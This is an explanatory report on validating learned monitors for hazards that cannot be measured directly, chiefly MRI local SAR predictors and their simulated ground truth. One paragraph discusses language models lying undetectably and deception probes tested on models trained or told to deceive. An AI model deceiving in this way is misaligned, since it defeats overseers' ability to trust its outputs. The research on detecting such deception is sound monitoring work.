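# Validating learned monitors for harms that cannot be observed in real time

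## Hazards that cannot be measured while they occur

A learned monitor is a model, fitted to data, that predicts a hazard nobody can measure while it occurs. It uses signals that instruments can measure, such as an image, a map of a magnetic field or the internal activity of a computer program. Engineers have built such monitors for MRI scanners, where radio waves warm tissue deep inside the patient, and AI researchers have built them to detect deception by language models.

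These monitors are hard to test because nobody records the true value of the hazard. Developers instead compare the monitor with simulated ground truth, which is the hazard's value as computed, or produced on purpose, in an artificial case. They treat this value as the correct answer in training and testing. For the scanner, the artificial case is a digital human body in a physics simulation, and for the language model, it is a model instructed or trained to lie.

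The dangerous error is underestimating the hazard. Suppose the limit is 10. If the true value is 11 and the monitor outputs 8, the machine keeps running above the limit. If the true value is 9 and the monitor outputs 12, the operator loses some time or image quality, but nobody is hurt.

An operator can also rely on a worst-case bound instead of individual predictions. This is a limit meant to hold for every case in a stated set. Because the bound ignores differences between patients, it is stricter than necessary for most people, and its reliability depends on how well the set represents actual patients. Either a prediction or a bound could serve as the safety basis, which is this report's term for the quantity and argument used to justify permission to operate. A hospital might permit a scan because the power stays below a level at which no body in a reference set overheats, or because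 a monitor predicts acceptable heating in this particular patient's head, with a margin for the monitor's known errors.

### When outcomes can serve as the test

Whether simulation has to come into the testing at all depends on how the harm becomes known.

Harms that cannot be measured as they occur can often be observed later. For example, a hospital model may predict in the evening which patients will deteriorate overnight, and by morning the staff know which ones did. After a few thousand patients, they can calculate how often the model missed a case without using simulated ground truth.

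Some harms can be measured only by invasive means. A surgeon can place a pressure sensor through the skull, but nobody would do that to a healthy volunteer to check a monitor. True values are therefore available only from a few very sick patients, animals or laboratory dummies. These all differ from the people the monitor is meant for, so the missing values have to be simulated.

Some harms are never measured during use, and no later event reliably reveals them. Predictions of these harms can only be compared with simulated ground truth.

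Measuring local heating during an MRI scan would be invasive, and in practice it is not done. A clean injury record is also weak evidence that a monitor rarely underestimates the heating. Skin burns are noticed, but a scan that exceeds the limit by a third in one spot deep in the brain may well cause no detectable damage.

### From electric field to injury

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet to align hydrogen nuclei in the body, tips them with short pulses of radio waves, and builds an image from their response. Most hospital scanners have magnets of 1.5 or 3 tesla. A 7-tesla machine resolves finer detail, particularly in the brain, and transmits at about 300 megahertz. The magnetic part of the radio wave tips the nuclei, but the accompanying electric field drives currents that warm the tissue.

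The standard measure of this warming is the specific absorption rate (SAR), the radio power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Laakso, Paulides and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap towards personalized approaches and safety considerations in non-ionizing radiation*, define it at each point as

SAR = σ|E|² / ρ

where σ is the electrical conductivity of the tissue, E the (root-mean-square) strength of the electric field and ρ the density of the tissue. Because the field enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the heating. Local SAR is this quantity averaged over 10 grams of tissue, and its highest value anywhere in the body is the peak local SAR.

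Temperature follows from SAR through the bioheat equation:

ρC ∂T/∂t = ∇·(K∇T) − B₀(T − T_B) + M₀ + ρ·SAR

The left side is the rate at which a piece of tissue warms, multiplied by its density and its heat capacity C. On the right, the first term is heat conducted to or from neighbouring tissue, and the second is heat that blood at temperature T_B carries away. M₀ is heat from the body's own metabolism, and the last term is heat from the scanner. Soft tissue needs roughly 3,500 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree, so a local SAR of 10 watts per kilogram for six minutes would warm a spot by about 1 °C if no heat escaped. Blood flow and conduction make the real rise smaller, by an amount that varies between people and between tissues.

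Injury depends on how hot the tissue gets and for how long. In *Using U‐Nets to Predict the Effects of Head Motion*, Blanter, Plumley and colleagues (2026) call SAR an intermediary parameter that relates absorbed power to the heating that follows. Even with a perfect prediction of local SAR, estimating temperature from absorbed power and damage from temperature would still depend on separate models and on how cautiously the limits are set.

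### Why nobody can measure the electric field in a living head

MRI can measure B1+ maps but not electric fields, as Blanter and colleagues note. B1+ is the component of the scanner's radio-frequency magnetic field that excites the tissue. Operators can routinely map it inside a person because it acts directly on the nuclei that produce the image. The electric field has no comparable effect on the signal.

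Local heating cannot be reliably worked out from the measured magnetic field, even though the same physical laws link the two. The B1+ map covers only one component of the magnetic field, and Brink, Yousefi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Personalized local SAR prediction for parallel transmit neuroimaging at 7T* that errors in local SAR may not always show up in it. A simulation can match the measured map closely and still predict the heating incorrectly.

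Laakso and colleagues judge direct invasive measurement with probes in human tissue to be practically impossible. Thermometry works better in a phantom, a dummy filled with material that imitates tissue. A phantom has no blood flow or metabolism, so the bioheat equation reduces at the start of heating to SAR = C·dT/dt, and an early temperature reading gives the SAR directly. This simplification does not hold in a living head. As a result, nobody can check the simulated SAR distribution against measurements in a living person, which Brink and colleagues describe as a general limitation of radio-frequency exposure assessment.

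The scanner can monitor only the SAR averaged over the head or the whole body, which it estimates reasonably well from the power it measures going in.

### Why total power does not fix the local peak

With a single transmit channel, the average would be a decent guide to the peak, because the pattern of the electric field stays fixed for a given person in a given position and more power scales it up. If someone knew the peak per watt for that person, a power meter would be enough to track the peak.

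A single transmit channel gives poor images at 7 tesla. The radio wavelength is comparable to the size of the head, so the waves reinforce one another in some places and cancel in others, producing bright and dark patches unrelated to anatomy. To correct this, parallel transmission drives several channels with separately chosen strengths and phases, which together are called a drive setting. A good drive setting evens out the magnetic field, but the channels' electric fields also add up and can reinforce one another in unintended spots. Brink and colleagues report that local SAR at a given input power can vary by as much as 600% with the excitation pattern. Differences in anatomy, including how the head sits in the coil, account for up to another 70%.

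A compact formula captures the dependence on the drive. For each point in the body there is a Q-matrix, a table of numbers that gives the local SAR there for any drive setting:

SAR = wᴴQw

Here w is the list of channel drives, each a complex number with a strength and a phase, and wᴴ is the same list written as a row with the phases reversed. The diagonal entries of Q give the heating at that point from each channel alone at unit strength. The off-diagonal entries describe how the fields of each pair of channels combine there. The formula multiplies each entry by the two corresponding drives and sums the results.

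In a two-channel example, the Q-matrix at point A has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. If both channels run at unit strength and in phase, w = (1, 1), the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.6. Reversing the phase of the second channel, w = (1, −1), changes the sign of the cross terms, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. The heating differs ninefold at the same input power. At point B, elsewhere in the head, the fields meet with the opposite sign, so the off-diagonal entries are −0.8.

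| Drive setting | Input power | SAR at point A | SAR at point B | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In phase, (1, 1) | 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Opposite phase, (1, −1) | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A quarter cycle apart, (1, i) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Reversing the phase moves the hot spot from A to B without lowering the peak. Setting the channels a quarter cycle apart does lower the peak, but a power meter would read the same at all three settings. In the example's illustrative units, no drive setting with an input power of 2 can push either point above 3.6. Relying on this worst-case bound would be safe whatever the phases, but it would mean treating the quarter-cycle setting as almost twice as hot as it is.

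Real systems are larger. An eight-channel scanner needs 64 real numbers to describe each Q-matrix, and a body model, the digital body used in field simulations, can have several million cells, each with its own matrix. The calculations can still be done in real time. *Real‐time specific absorption rate supervision for a 32‐channel RF transmit system* (Fiedler, Orzada and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that samples the strength and phase of all 32 channels, computes local SAR continuously on a graphics processor from a compressed set of matrices, and cuts the radio signal less than 100 microseconds after it triggers a shutdown. So w can be known very well, but Q is a problem because it comes from a simulation of a body model. Unless somebody has built a model of the patient being scanned, the supervisor computes the heating in a different person's head.

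### The legal limits on local SAR

IEC 60601-2-33, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard, governs the safety of MRI equipment. Its current edition, the fourth, dates from August 2022. The standard limits specific absorption rate (SAR) differently for two kinds of transmit coil: volume coils, which produce a fairly even field over a large region, and local coils, which sit close to one part of the body. According to Fiedler and colleagues' summary of the current edition, local coils need conservative estimates of local SAR and whole-body SAR, while volume coils need whole-body SAR, head SAR and either partial-body or local SAR. Arrays for parallel transmission can have features of both kinds, so the right control depends on how the operator uses them.

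The local limits for local transmit coils, in watts per kilogram averaged over six minutes, are:

| Operating mode | Head | Trunk | Extremities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First level controlled (under medical supervision) | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The average over any ten seconds may be at most twice these values. The figures come from the 2010 third edition, which the University of Minnesota's imaging centre reproduces in CMRR's *IEC-SAR Compliance*. They appear to be unchanged in the fourth edition. IEC (2022) lists no revision of them among that edition's significant technical changes, and *Advanced Radio Frequency Applicators for Thermal Magnetic Resonance Theranostics of Brain Tumors* (2023) still applies 20 W/kg to the head in the first level controlled mode.

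The 7-tesla head coil in *Fast Hadamard-Encoded 7T Spectroscopic Imaging of Human Brain* produces a peak local SAR of 2.32 W/kg per watt of total input in its standard drive setting, so an average input of only about 4.3 watts would reach the normal-mode limit on local SAR. The limit on average head SAR for volume coils is 3.2 W/kg, and a 5-kilogram head would have to absorb 16 watts to reach it. This coil would therefore reach the local limit at a much lower power than the average limit.

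The choice of which quantity to limit matters as much as the value of the limit, because a scan can comply under one safety basis while exceeding the limit that another would impose on the same tissue. *Evaluation of the RF depositions at 3T in routine clinical scans* (2024) simulated an adult male body in an ordinary 3-tesla volume coil at the permitted whole-body average of 2 W/kg. With the pelvis at the centre of the coil, the scan met the whole-body and partial-body limits, yet 3.29% of the local SAR values in the trunk exceeded 10 W/kg. This result does not show that such scans injure people.

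### A hazard without a physical unit

Deception by a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, raises the same problem in a harder form. A model may say something it takes to be false without the transcript showing it, since an honest mistake and a lie can match word for word. Some lies are discovered later but many probably never are, so outcomes give at best a partial test of a monitor's accuracy. Researchers have responded by building probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and testing them on models instructed or deliberately trained to deceive. The simulated ground truth in these tests is a label marking an answer as a lie. In the scanner, physicists agree on what local SAR is and on the equations behind it, and their doubts are about how closely the simulated body resembles the patient. For language models, the label itself is open to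 dispute, because a lie staged for a test may differ in kind from the lies a monitor is supposed to catch, and there is no settled account of what it means for a model to take something to be false.

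## How simulated ground truth is made and checked

The ground truth for a heating monitor comes from a series of calculations. A team builds a digital body, assigns electrical properties to its tissues and places it inside a model of the transmit coil. A field solver computes the electric field, and other software converts the field into Q-matrices and averages them over 10 grams of tissue. Errors in any of these steps carry over to networks trained on the results.

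### The calculation, step by step

A body model starts as a scan of a real person. Someone marks the tissues in the images, and software converts the marked images into a grid of small cells, each labeled as one tissue. Laakso and colleagues trace today's models to digital models from the late 1990s and to the Virtual Family, a set of models from the IT'IS Foundation in Zürich.

The main assumption at this step is that the tissue boundaries are correctly placed. For the child model in *Development, validation, and pilot MRI safety study*, three operators outlined the same structures. The overlap between their outlines and the reference ranged from 0.81 for an upper-arm bone to 0.99 for the lungs, where 1 means identical. Such differences matter because an accurate estimate of radio-frequency exposure depends partly on realistic anatomy (*Effect of subject‐specific head morphometry on specific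 absorption rate estimates*).

Each tissue then needs a conductivity and a permittivity, which describes how strongly it polarises in an electric field. Most simulations take both from a database that dates from 1996. *Improved Radiofrequency Safety Modelling in MRI Using In Vivo Measurements* (Paillart, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the database's brain conductivities to samples from a single cadaver of unrecorded age and sex. At the frequency of a 3-tesla scanner, the database gives 0.58 siemens per metre for grey matter and 0.34 for white matter. MRI-based measurements in 17 living adults gave 0.74 and 0.66. The newer technique still needs validation, so the right values remain unsettled. For newborns there may be no published human measurements, as *Specific absorption rate and temperature in neonate models* notes, and most of the available data come from rats, mice, rabbits and pigs.

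Wang, Huang and Yucel (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in SAR Induced by Ultra-High-Field MRI RF Coil*, calculated how uncertainty in tissue properties affects SAR at 7 tesla. They let the conductivity and permittivity of six head tissues vary independently by up to 20% in either direction. Thousands of full simulations would have taken too long, so they ran 289, fitted a fast approximation to the results, and used it to evaluate 10,000 random combinations. SAR varied by up to 30% in some parts of the head. In the forehead, a high-end estimate of the 10-gram average SAR (the mean plus three standard deviations) was about 35% above the standard value. The disagreement over white matter is nearly twofold, far outside the range they tested.

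The coil model contains the conductors, capacitors and feed points of the real coil, but usually omits some of their surroundings. Paillart and colleagues left out the magnet, the gradient coils and the patient table. Sadeghi‐Tarakameh, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *A Numerical Alternative to MR Thermometry for Safety Validation*, left out receive arrays with up to 128 elements after tests showed that these barely changed the transmit field. To correct for the remaining differences, they adjusted the model until it reproduced the real coil's scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal sent into one channel bounces back or leaks into the others. The error that remains must be estimated from measurements, and for the coils discussed below, estimates range from 21% to about 130%.

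The field solver solves Maxwell's equations on a grid, and its answer depends on the size of the cells and on when the calculation stops. Sadeghi‐Tarakameh and colleagues refined the grid until the scattering parameters changed by less than 0.001 between passes. Paillart and colleagues ran their solver until the field energy met a threshold of −40 decibels. Neither threshold converts directly into a percentage error in peak local SAR. A team can estimate that error by repeating the calculation on a finer grid and seeing how much the peak value changes.

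For parallel transmission, the solver runs once per channel, with that channel at unit strength and the others silent, and stores the electric field at every point. Maxwell's equations are linear, so the field for any drive setting is the weighted sum w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … of these stored fields. Substituting the sum into the SAR formula gives the entries of the Q-matrix:

Qⱼₖ = σ (Eⱼ* · Eₖ) / ρ

The star means the phase is reversed. This step adds almost no error of its own, but SAR scales with the square of the field strength, so if every field is 10% too weak, the SAR comes out 19% too low.

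Finally, the software replaces the matrix at each point with an average over the surrounding 10 grams, which at the density of water is a cube about 2.2 centimetres wide. Near the skin the cube would include air, so each program needs a rule for reshaping it, and different rules can give different peaks from the same fields. Averaging also flattens narrow hot spots. In a phantom that Paillart and colleagues simulated, the peak was 24.9 W/kg when averaged over 1 gram and 13.6 W/kg when averaged over 10. Both values are correct, but they are different quantities, so it would be invalid to judge a monitor trained on one against a limit written for the other.

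### Heating a phantom

The coil model is easiest to check in a phantom, because researchers know the phantom's shape and electrical properties and can heat it safely. In *Tier-based formalism for safety assessment of custom-built radio-frequency transmit coils*, Steensma, Sadeghi-Tarakameh and colleagues (2022) used a phantom to test an eight-channel array for prostate imaging at 7 tesla. They made one comparison of B1+ and one of SAR at each of four drive settings.

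The team measured SAR with MR thermometry. The resonance frequency of hydrogen nuclei in water shifts slightly with temperature, so the scanner can map warming from changes in the signal's phase. The team applied 20 watts per channel for six minutes and calculated SAR from the rate of warming in the first minute, before much heat had spread.

They then subtracted the simulated map from the measured one, point by point, and divided each difference by the highest simulated value. They defined modelling uncertainty as the positive difference that only 0.1% of points exceed. In the worst drive setting, it was 64% for B1+ (compared as the square of the field) and 77% for SAR. Each map has about 4,000 points, so only about four lie above that cut-off, and the exact figure depends on very little data.

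Across the four settings, the size of the B1+ error was not clearly related to the size of the SAR error. Steensma and colleagues therefore double the safety factor when a team has checked only B1+. They did this for a second array, an eight-channel head coil at 10.5 tesla, whose B1+ maps gave a modelling uncertainty of 21%.

Thermometry has errors too. For one parallel-transmit coil, *Assessment of radio-frequency heating of a parallel transmit coil in a phantom* reports an uncertainty of 7.78% from the phantom's material properties and 17.94% from all factors under the experimenters' control. A plausible error in the position of a temperature probe alone accounts for 9.21%. A 15% mismatch between simulated and measured temperatures could therefore come from errors in either the simulation or the measurement.

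### Estimating the SAR error without a thermometer

Thermometry also needs about 100 watts of average power, enough to endanger the sensitive receive electronics in many head coils. Sadeghi‐Tarakameh and colleagues instead estimate the SAR error from B1+ maps alone. They assume that the real magnetic field differs from the simulated one by some weighted sum of the simulated channel fields:

ΔB = λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂ + …

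Because Maxwell's equations are linear, the error in the electric field must then be the same weighted sum of the channels' electric fields:

ΔE = λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + …

Anyone who knew the weights λ could calculate the SAR error directly. But a B1+ map has far more points than there are channels, and no set of weights fits all of them exactly. The method therefore searches for weights that are compatible with the measurements:

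1. Choose a drive setting, map B1+ in the phantom and calculate its overall difference from the simulated map.
2. Alter the simulated drive at random 100,000 times, keeping each channel's change within the B1+ error measured for that channel.
3. Keep every altered drive whose B1+ map differs from the original simulation by no more than the measured map did.
4. Calculate the peak local SAR for each of these drives, and take the 99.9th percentile of the deviations from the original peak as the modelling uncertainty.
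5. Repeat for other drive settings and use the largest result.

The team compared this with thermometry on a 16-channel body coil at 10.5 tesla. For one drive setting, the error was 36% by thermometry and 49% by the numerical method. For the other, it was 40% and 46%. The setting with the larger B1+ error (36%, against 28%) had the smaller estimated SAR uncertainty, which fits the finding of Steensma and colleagues that the two do not track each other. The thermometry reference may be a little low, since heat can spread out of the hottest spots during the ten minutes of heating.

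A second test used an eight-channel head coil and a phantom with eight temperature probes. The largest uncertainty across four drive settings was 43%. The team then tried three new random settings, and raising the simulated SAR by 43% covered all 24 probe readings.

So the method was conservative in all of the few cases the team tried. They calculate that a proper test of one of their coils needs at least 37 random drive settings. Even 37 may be too few, because their formula gives the sample size needed to estimate the average error, while step 5 is meant to find the largest.

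The team tested a single setting for the three 16-channel head coils that it later used, with regulatory approval, in people. The resulting safety factors were 2.42, 1.71 and 1.92. Removing the allowances for power metering and differences between people leaves modelling uncertainties of roughly 130%, 50% and 75%. The team attributes the highest value to transformers between neighbouring elements, which are hard to model.

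The central assumption fails if something inside the coil resonates, such as a receive element that has not switched off properly, because its field may not be a combination of the channel fields. Incorrect tissue properties cause a similar problem. The team knows the conductivity of a phantom, but using the wrong conductivity for a head changes the electric field in ways that reweighting the channels may not reproduce.

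### Comparing magnetic fields in volunteers

B1+ mapping is harmless, so researchers can also compare simulation and measurement in living people. Paillart and colleagues did this with 16 healthy volunteers at 3 tesla. They simulated three body models, chose the one that best matched each volunteer, and ran it once with the database value for brain conductivity, averaged over the brain, and once with the higher value from living people. They ran a similar comparison on a phantom, once with its measured conductivity and once with about half that value.

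| Object | Conductivity in the simulation (S/m) | Error in B1+ magnitude | Error in B1+ phase | Simulated average SAR (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 0.24 (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 4.7 |
| Phantom | 0.47 (measured) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 9.2 |
| Brain | 0.46 (database) | 0.054 | 0.362 | 11.4 |
| Brain | 0.70 (living people) | 0.056 | 0.221 | 15.6 |

The errors are root-mean-square differences from the measured map. The SAR values apply only while the pulse is on, so they can't be compared with the six-minute limits. In the phantom, the wrong conductivity halved the simulated SAR but hardly affected the match in B1+ magnitude. In the brain, the higher conductivity raised the simulated SAR by 37% and made the magnitude match very slightly worse, so checking magnitude alone would have given no reason to suspect the lower conductivity.

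Part of the explanation is that the team scaled each simulated map to agree with the measured one at the centre of the brain. The comparison therefore tests the pattern of the field and says nothing about its absolute strength. The rest follows from Maxwell's equations, which give the electric field as

E = ∇×B / [μ₀(σ + iωε)]

where ∇×B describes how the magnetic field changes from place to place, μ₀ is a constant, ω is the frequency of the radio wave multiplied by 2π, and ε is the permittivity. Heating thus depends on the spatial changes in all three components of the magnetic field, and on the tissue's electrical properties, whereas a B1+ map shows the value of only one component.

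The phase of B1+ distinguished the two conductivities much better, but MRI cannot measure this phase directly. The team took it to be half the total phase of the received signal, an approximation that generally holds up to 3 tesla. The phase check is less dependable at 7 tesla, where local heating is a greater concern.

Simulations can also be checked against the total power the body absorbs. For one volunteer, the scanner's records implied that the body absorbed 973 watts during the pulse, while the simulation gave 582 watts with the database conductivity and 633 with the higher one. The body model lacked forearms and lower legs, which probably explains some of the gap, but Paillart and colleagues think the mismatch between measured and simulated power in people still needs an explanation.

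### Deriving SAR from a living brain

In *Feasibility study of subject‐specific, brain specific‐absorption‐rate maps retrieved from MRI data* (2025), Martinez, Zanovello and colleagues tried to map SAR from measurements of the person being scanned. They scanned two volunteers at 3 tesla, estimated conductivity from the phase of the signal, calculated the electric field from spatial changes in B1+, and then computed SAR. Scanning took about nine minutes and processing about three, whereas a conventional simulation can take hours.

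Since B1+ is only part of the magnetic field, the values in the raw maps were too low. The team multiplied them by 3.08 for grey matter, 1.79 for white matter and 2.59 for the fluid around the brain. The correction factors for 10-gram averages were close to 2. All these factors came from simulations of many anatomies, so the corrected map is partly a simulation result and cannot serve as an independent check on simulation.

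The team compared the corrected maps with a simulation of each volunteer's own head. The point-by-point correlation was 0.52 for one volunteer and 0.50 for the other, rising to 0.61 and 0.70 after 10-gram averaging. The peaks agreed closely, at 5.22 against 5.04 W/kg and 6.11 against 6.15, though with only two volunteers this could be luck. The correlation weakened at high SAR values, and the team suspects this is because the two methods put the hot spots in different places. The team's noise filtering may also have removed real hot spots at the surface of the brain.

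Better scans would bring only limited improvement. Even with simulated B1+ maps from a digital body, where the full answer was known, the method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.67 with that answer, or 0.63 after averaging. The reference simulations were also crude, since they ended at the neck and treated everything except brain tissue and its fluid as fat. The measured maps left out the skull and skin, so they would not have shown a hot spot in the scalp.

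### Deciding whether a simulation is credible enough

Engineers ask whether a simulation is good enough for a particular decision, since none of these checks establishes that it is right in general. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set out a procedure for doing this with medical devices in its 2018 standard V&V 40. A team first states the question it wants to answer and the simulation's role in answering it (the "context of use"). It then rates the risk of relying on the simulation, which grows with the simulation's influence on the decision and with the harm a wrong decision could do.

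That rating determines how much evidence the team needs. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing its output for a sphere with the known formula and by refining the grid to see whether the result changes. Validation compares the output with measurements of the real system. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much uncertain inputs, such as tissue conductivity, could change the result. The team also has to judge whether its validation tests resemble the intended use closely enough to count as evidence.

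A simulation used only to rank two coil designs needs modest evidence. Using one to set the power limit for human scans carries high risk, because no direct measurement of local SAR would reveal an error. The evidence behind such limits is strongest for a coil around a uniform gel, but the limits apply to a coil around a living head. Extending the evidence from gel to head is harder to defend than the solver's numerical error.

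The US Food and Drug Administration took a similar risk-based approach in its November 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance accepts several kinds of evidence, including bench tests and measurements in living subjects, and sets no general accuracy threshold. It covers models built on physical principles but excludes purely data-driven ones, such as machine-learning models. For a heating monitor, it therefore applies to the simulation that generates the correct answers but not to the network trained on them.

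Steensma and colleagues offer a more concrete version for transmit coils, in which teams with better evidence can use a higher power limit. Without a simulation, a team must assume that a single 10-gram volume of tissue absorbs all the power, which limited their prostate array to 0.025 watts per channel. A simulation checked against B1+ maps raised the limit to 2.4 watts, and adding thermometry raised it to 4.5. The limit rose even though thermometry revealed a larger error than B1+ mapping had, because the team no longer had to double the safety factor to cover an error it had not measured.

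### How the errors multiply

A test against simulated ground truth measures the monitor's error but not the simulation's, which can compound it. In an invented example, the simulated peak is up to 1.3 times the monitor's prediction, and the real peak is up to 1.2 times the simulated one. If both errors are at their largest in the same patient, the real peak is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times the prediction. A prediction of 8 W/kg would then correspond to a simulated peak of 10.4 W/kg and a real peak of about 12.5 W/kg.

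A team that knows only about the factor of 1.3 would stop the scan at a prediction of 7.7 W/kg to stay within a limit of 10 W/kg. The real peak could have reached 12 W/kg by then. To allow for both errors, the team would have to stop at a prediction of 6.4 W/kg.

Steensma and colleagues and Sadeghi‐Tarakameh and colleagues both combine separate sources of error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less strict than multiplying the two worst cases. Here their method gives √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, or a factor of 1.36. It suits independent errors, which seldom reach their extremes together.

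Testing a monitor on more simulated bodies would not expose an error that affects every case in the same direction. If the standard value for brain conductivity makes the simulated specific absorption rate (SAR) too low, it does so in all the training and test bodies. A monitor could then match every simulated result exactly and still underestimate the heating in every patient.

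## Learned predictors of local SAR

Simulating the patient's own body would avoid the error from using another person's anatomy, but the patient would have to wait for every step of the calculation. Since 2018, several teams have trained neural networks to do part of this work in seconds. One design converts measured field maps directly into a map of local SAR, and a variant of it adds an anatomical image. Another uses a network only to label the tissues, then computes the fields with an ordinary solver. The newest design updates an existing set of Q-matrices after the head moves.

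### From B1+ maps to SAR

In *A deep learning method for image-based subject-specific local SAR assessment*, Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2020) trained a network for an eight-channel array that images the prostate at 7 tesla. They had body models of 23 people and simulated 250 random phase settings for each, which gave 5,750 pairs of a B1+ map and the matching SAR map.

The group describes the input more fully in a conference paper, *Experimental Validation of Subject-Specific Local SAR Assessment by Deep Learning* (Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues). The network receives the strength and phase of the field in five neighbouring slices of the B1+ map, half a centimetre apart, and returns the 10-gram average SAR for the middle slice. It needs the neighbours because the average depends on tissue above and below the slice. To make the simulated maps resemble real ones, the team expressed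 every phase relative to the first channel, as a scanner would, and deleted regions where the field was too weak or too strong for the mapping method to be accurate.

The network is a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The first produces a SAR map from the B1+ map. The second tries to tell such maps from simulated ones, and the first improves by making this harder. The training also penalises plain numerical error, and this is where the team built in its preference for overestimation. An early version from 2018 (Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues, in *On-line Subject-Specific Local SAR Assessment by Deep Learning*) used two penalties:

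L₁ = Σ wᵢ |trueᵢ − predictedᵢ|

L₂ = max(0, highest true value − highest predicted value)

The first penalty adds up the errors at all points i. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the true SAR, so an error in a hot spot counts more than the same error in cool tissue. The second penalty depends only on the peak. If the true peak is 3 W/kg and the network predicts 2.5, the second penalty is 0.5. If it predicts 3.5, the second penalty is zero, but the first still applies.

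That version also took images separating water from fat as input, and it covered only the slice where the team expected the highest SAR. The team tested it on each body in turn after training on the other 22. The mean error was 17% and the worst underestimation 24%. The 2020 network overestimated the peak by 15% on average and underestimated it in 13% of cases. The lopsided penalty makes underestimation rarer by raising predictions on average, but it doesn't limit how large an underestimate can be. *Conditional safety margins for less conservative peak local SAR assessment* (Meliadò, Sbrizzi and colleagues, 2020) had to multiply the network's predictions by 1.62 to cover all 5,750 simulated cases, which means the worst prediction was about 38% too low.

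The group also tried the network on four healthy volunteers from outside the database, with two drive settings each. The predictions took about a second. One predicted peak was 2% below the reference value and the others were 2% to 21% above it. The reference values were also simulated. The team built a model of each volunteer from fat, muscle and skin, then chose the drive whose simulated B1+ map came closest to the measured one, so the network and the reference relied on the same measured map. The test is good evidence that the network can handle the noise and gaps in real maps, but weak evidence about the heating in those four people.

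Later versions attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in steps to capture its broad pattern and then enlarges it again to restore the detail. For every point it gives both a SAR value and an uncertainty σ, and the penalty at each point is

½ (true − predicted)² / σ² + ½ log σ²

A large σ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the total is lowest when σ is large only where the errors are large. σ therefore captures noise in the data. To estimate the uncertainty due to limited training data, the team ran each map through the network fifty times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. Both estimates apply to patients similar to those in the training set. Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues added a separate check to flag scans far from anything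 the team had simulated.

Learned predictors have been harder to extend to ordinary hospital scanners. In *Deep Learning-Based Local SAR Assessment for Body Imaging at 3T* (2025), Meliadò, Kikken and colleagues trained a network on male and female trunks with arms. The network showed promise overall but considerably underestimated peak local SAR in some cases. The group's follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Local SAR Assessment in 3T Body MRI* (2026), is about predicting hot spots better.

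### Adding an anatomical image

An anatomical image shows which tissue lies where, which a B1+ map does not show directly.

*MRSaiFE* (2021) tested a network that predicted local SAR from the anatomical image alone. At both 3 and 7 tesla, its residual error was below 11% and its SAR maps had a structural similarity above 84% with the simulated maps. Its many training images came from few body models. For the 3-tesla version, Winkler, Motovilova and colleagues placed two body models at 224 positions in a body coil and took 102 slices at each position, 40 from one model and 62 from the other, which gave 22,848 training pairs. The input was a greyscale picture of the body model, standing in for a real MRI image, and the output SAR was averaged over 1 gram of tissue instead of 10.

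An anatomical image contains no information about the coil's drive setting. A network given only that image can learn to predict the heating for one fixed drive setting, but its prediction stays the same when the phases change, so it is unsuited to parallel transmission.

In *Deep learning-based local SAR prediction using B1 maps and structural MRI* (2023), Gokyar, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict the SAR map and its peak for parallel transmission in the head at 7 tesla. The network takes B1+ maps and structural images as separate input channels. It is three-dimensional, so it processes a block of the head at once instead of one slice at a time. The structural images can be the quick ones that operators take to position a scan, so they add little scanning time. The training and test sets shared slices from the same heads, which tends to make accuracy look better than it would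 be on a new patient.

More recently, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem for an ultra-high-field head coil in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Specific Absorption Rate*. They say SAR is hard to predict because it depends on individual anatomy and tissue properties.

### From one scan to a body model

Brink and colleagues gave the network the narrower task of labelling the tissues in a T1-weighted scan, a standard anatomical image that takes about three minutes and is part of almost every brain examination. A conventional solver then computes the electric fields in the labelled head.

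For training data, the team scanned ten healthy volunteers with several kinds of MRI and combined each person's images, with much manual correction, into a reference model with eight tissue types: internal air, bone, muscle, fat, white matter, grey matter, the fluid around the brain, and the eyes. The network had to reproduce this model from the T1-weighted scan alone. It consists of three subnetworks, one for each slice direction. Each subnetwork has a shared first half, which extracts image features, and nine separate second halves, one for each tissue type and one for the background. The program adds the three subnetworks' outputs and gives each point the label with the highest total.

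The team trained on nine volunteers and tested on the tenth, repeating this until every volunteer had been tested on. The average overlap with the reference model was 0.87, where 1 means identical. Overlap was lowest for fat, with a median of 0.80. Many of the errors were in the lower neck, where the image is faint. These mattered little because local SAR there is usually low.

Brink and colleagues then simulated the reference and network versions of each head in the same coil with the same tissue properties, so any difference in SAR could come only from the labels. In a conventional single-channel coil, peak SAR in the two versions agreed to within 3.0%, while it varied by 37.2% between volunteers.

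For parallel transmission, Brink and colleagues compared the two versions at 1,000 random drive settings of an eight-channel coil. On average, the network's head models overestimated peak local SAR by 1.5%, and in 95% of settings any underestimate was below 4.8%. Raising every prediction by 4.8% would cover those 95% of settings and leave the average about 6.3% too high, which is the margin they report. To cover 99% of settings, the margin rises to 9%.

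The baseline for comparison was the usual approach, which relies on models of other people's bodies. For each volunteer and drive setting, it used the highest peak local SAR found in the other nine reference models. This overestimated the volunteer's own peak by 34% on average, and by more than 95% in one case out of twenty. Taking the highest of nine values makes the baseline cautious by design. A single generic body model would overestimate less on average but underestimate more often.

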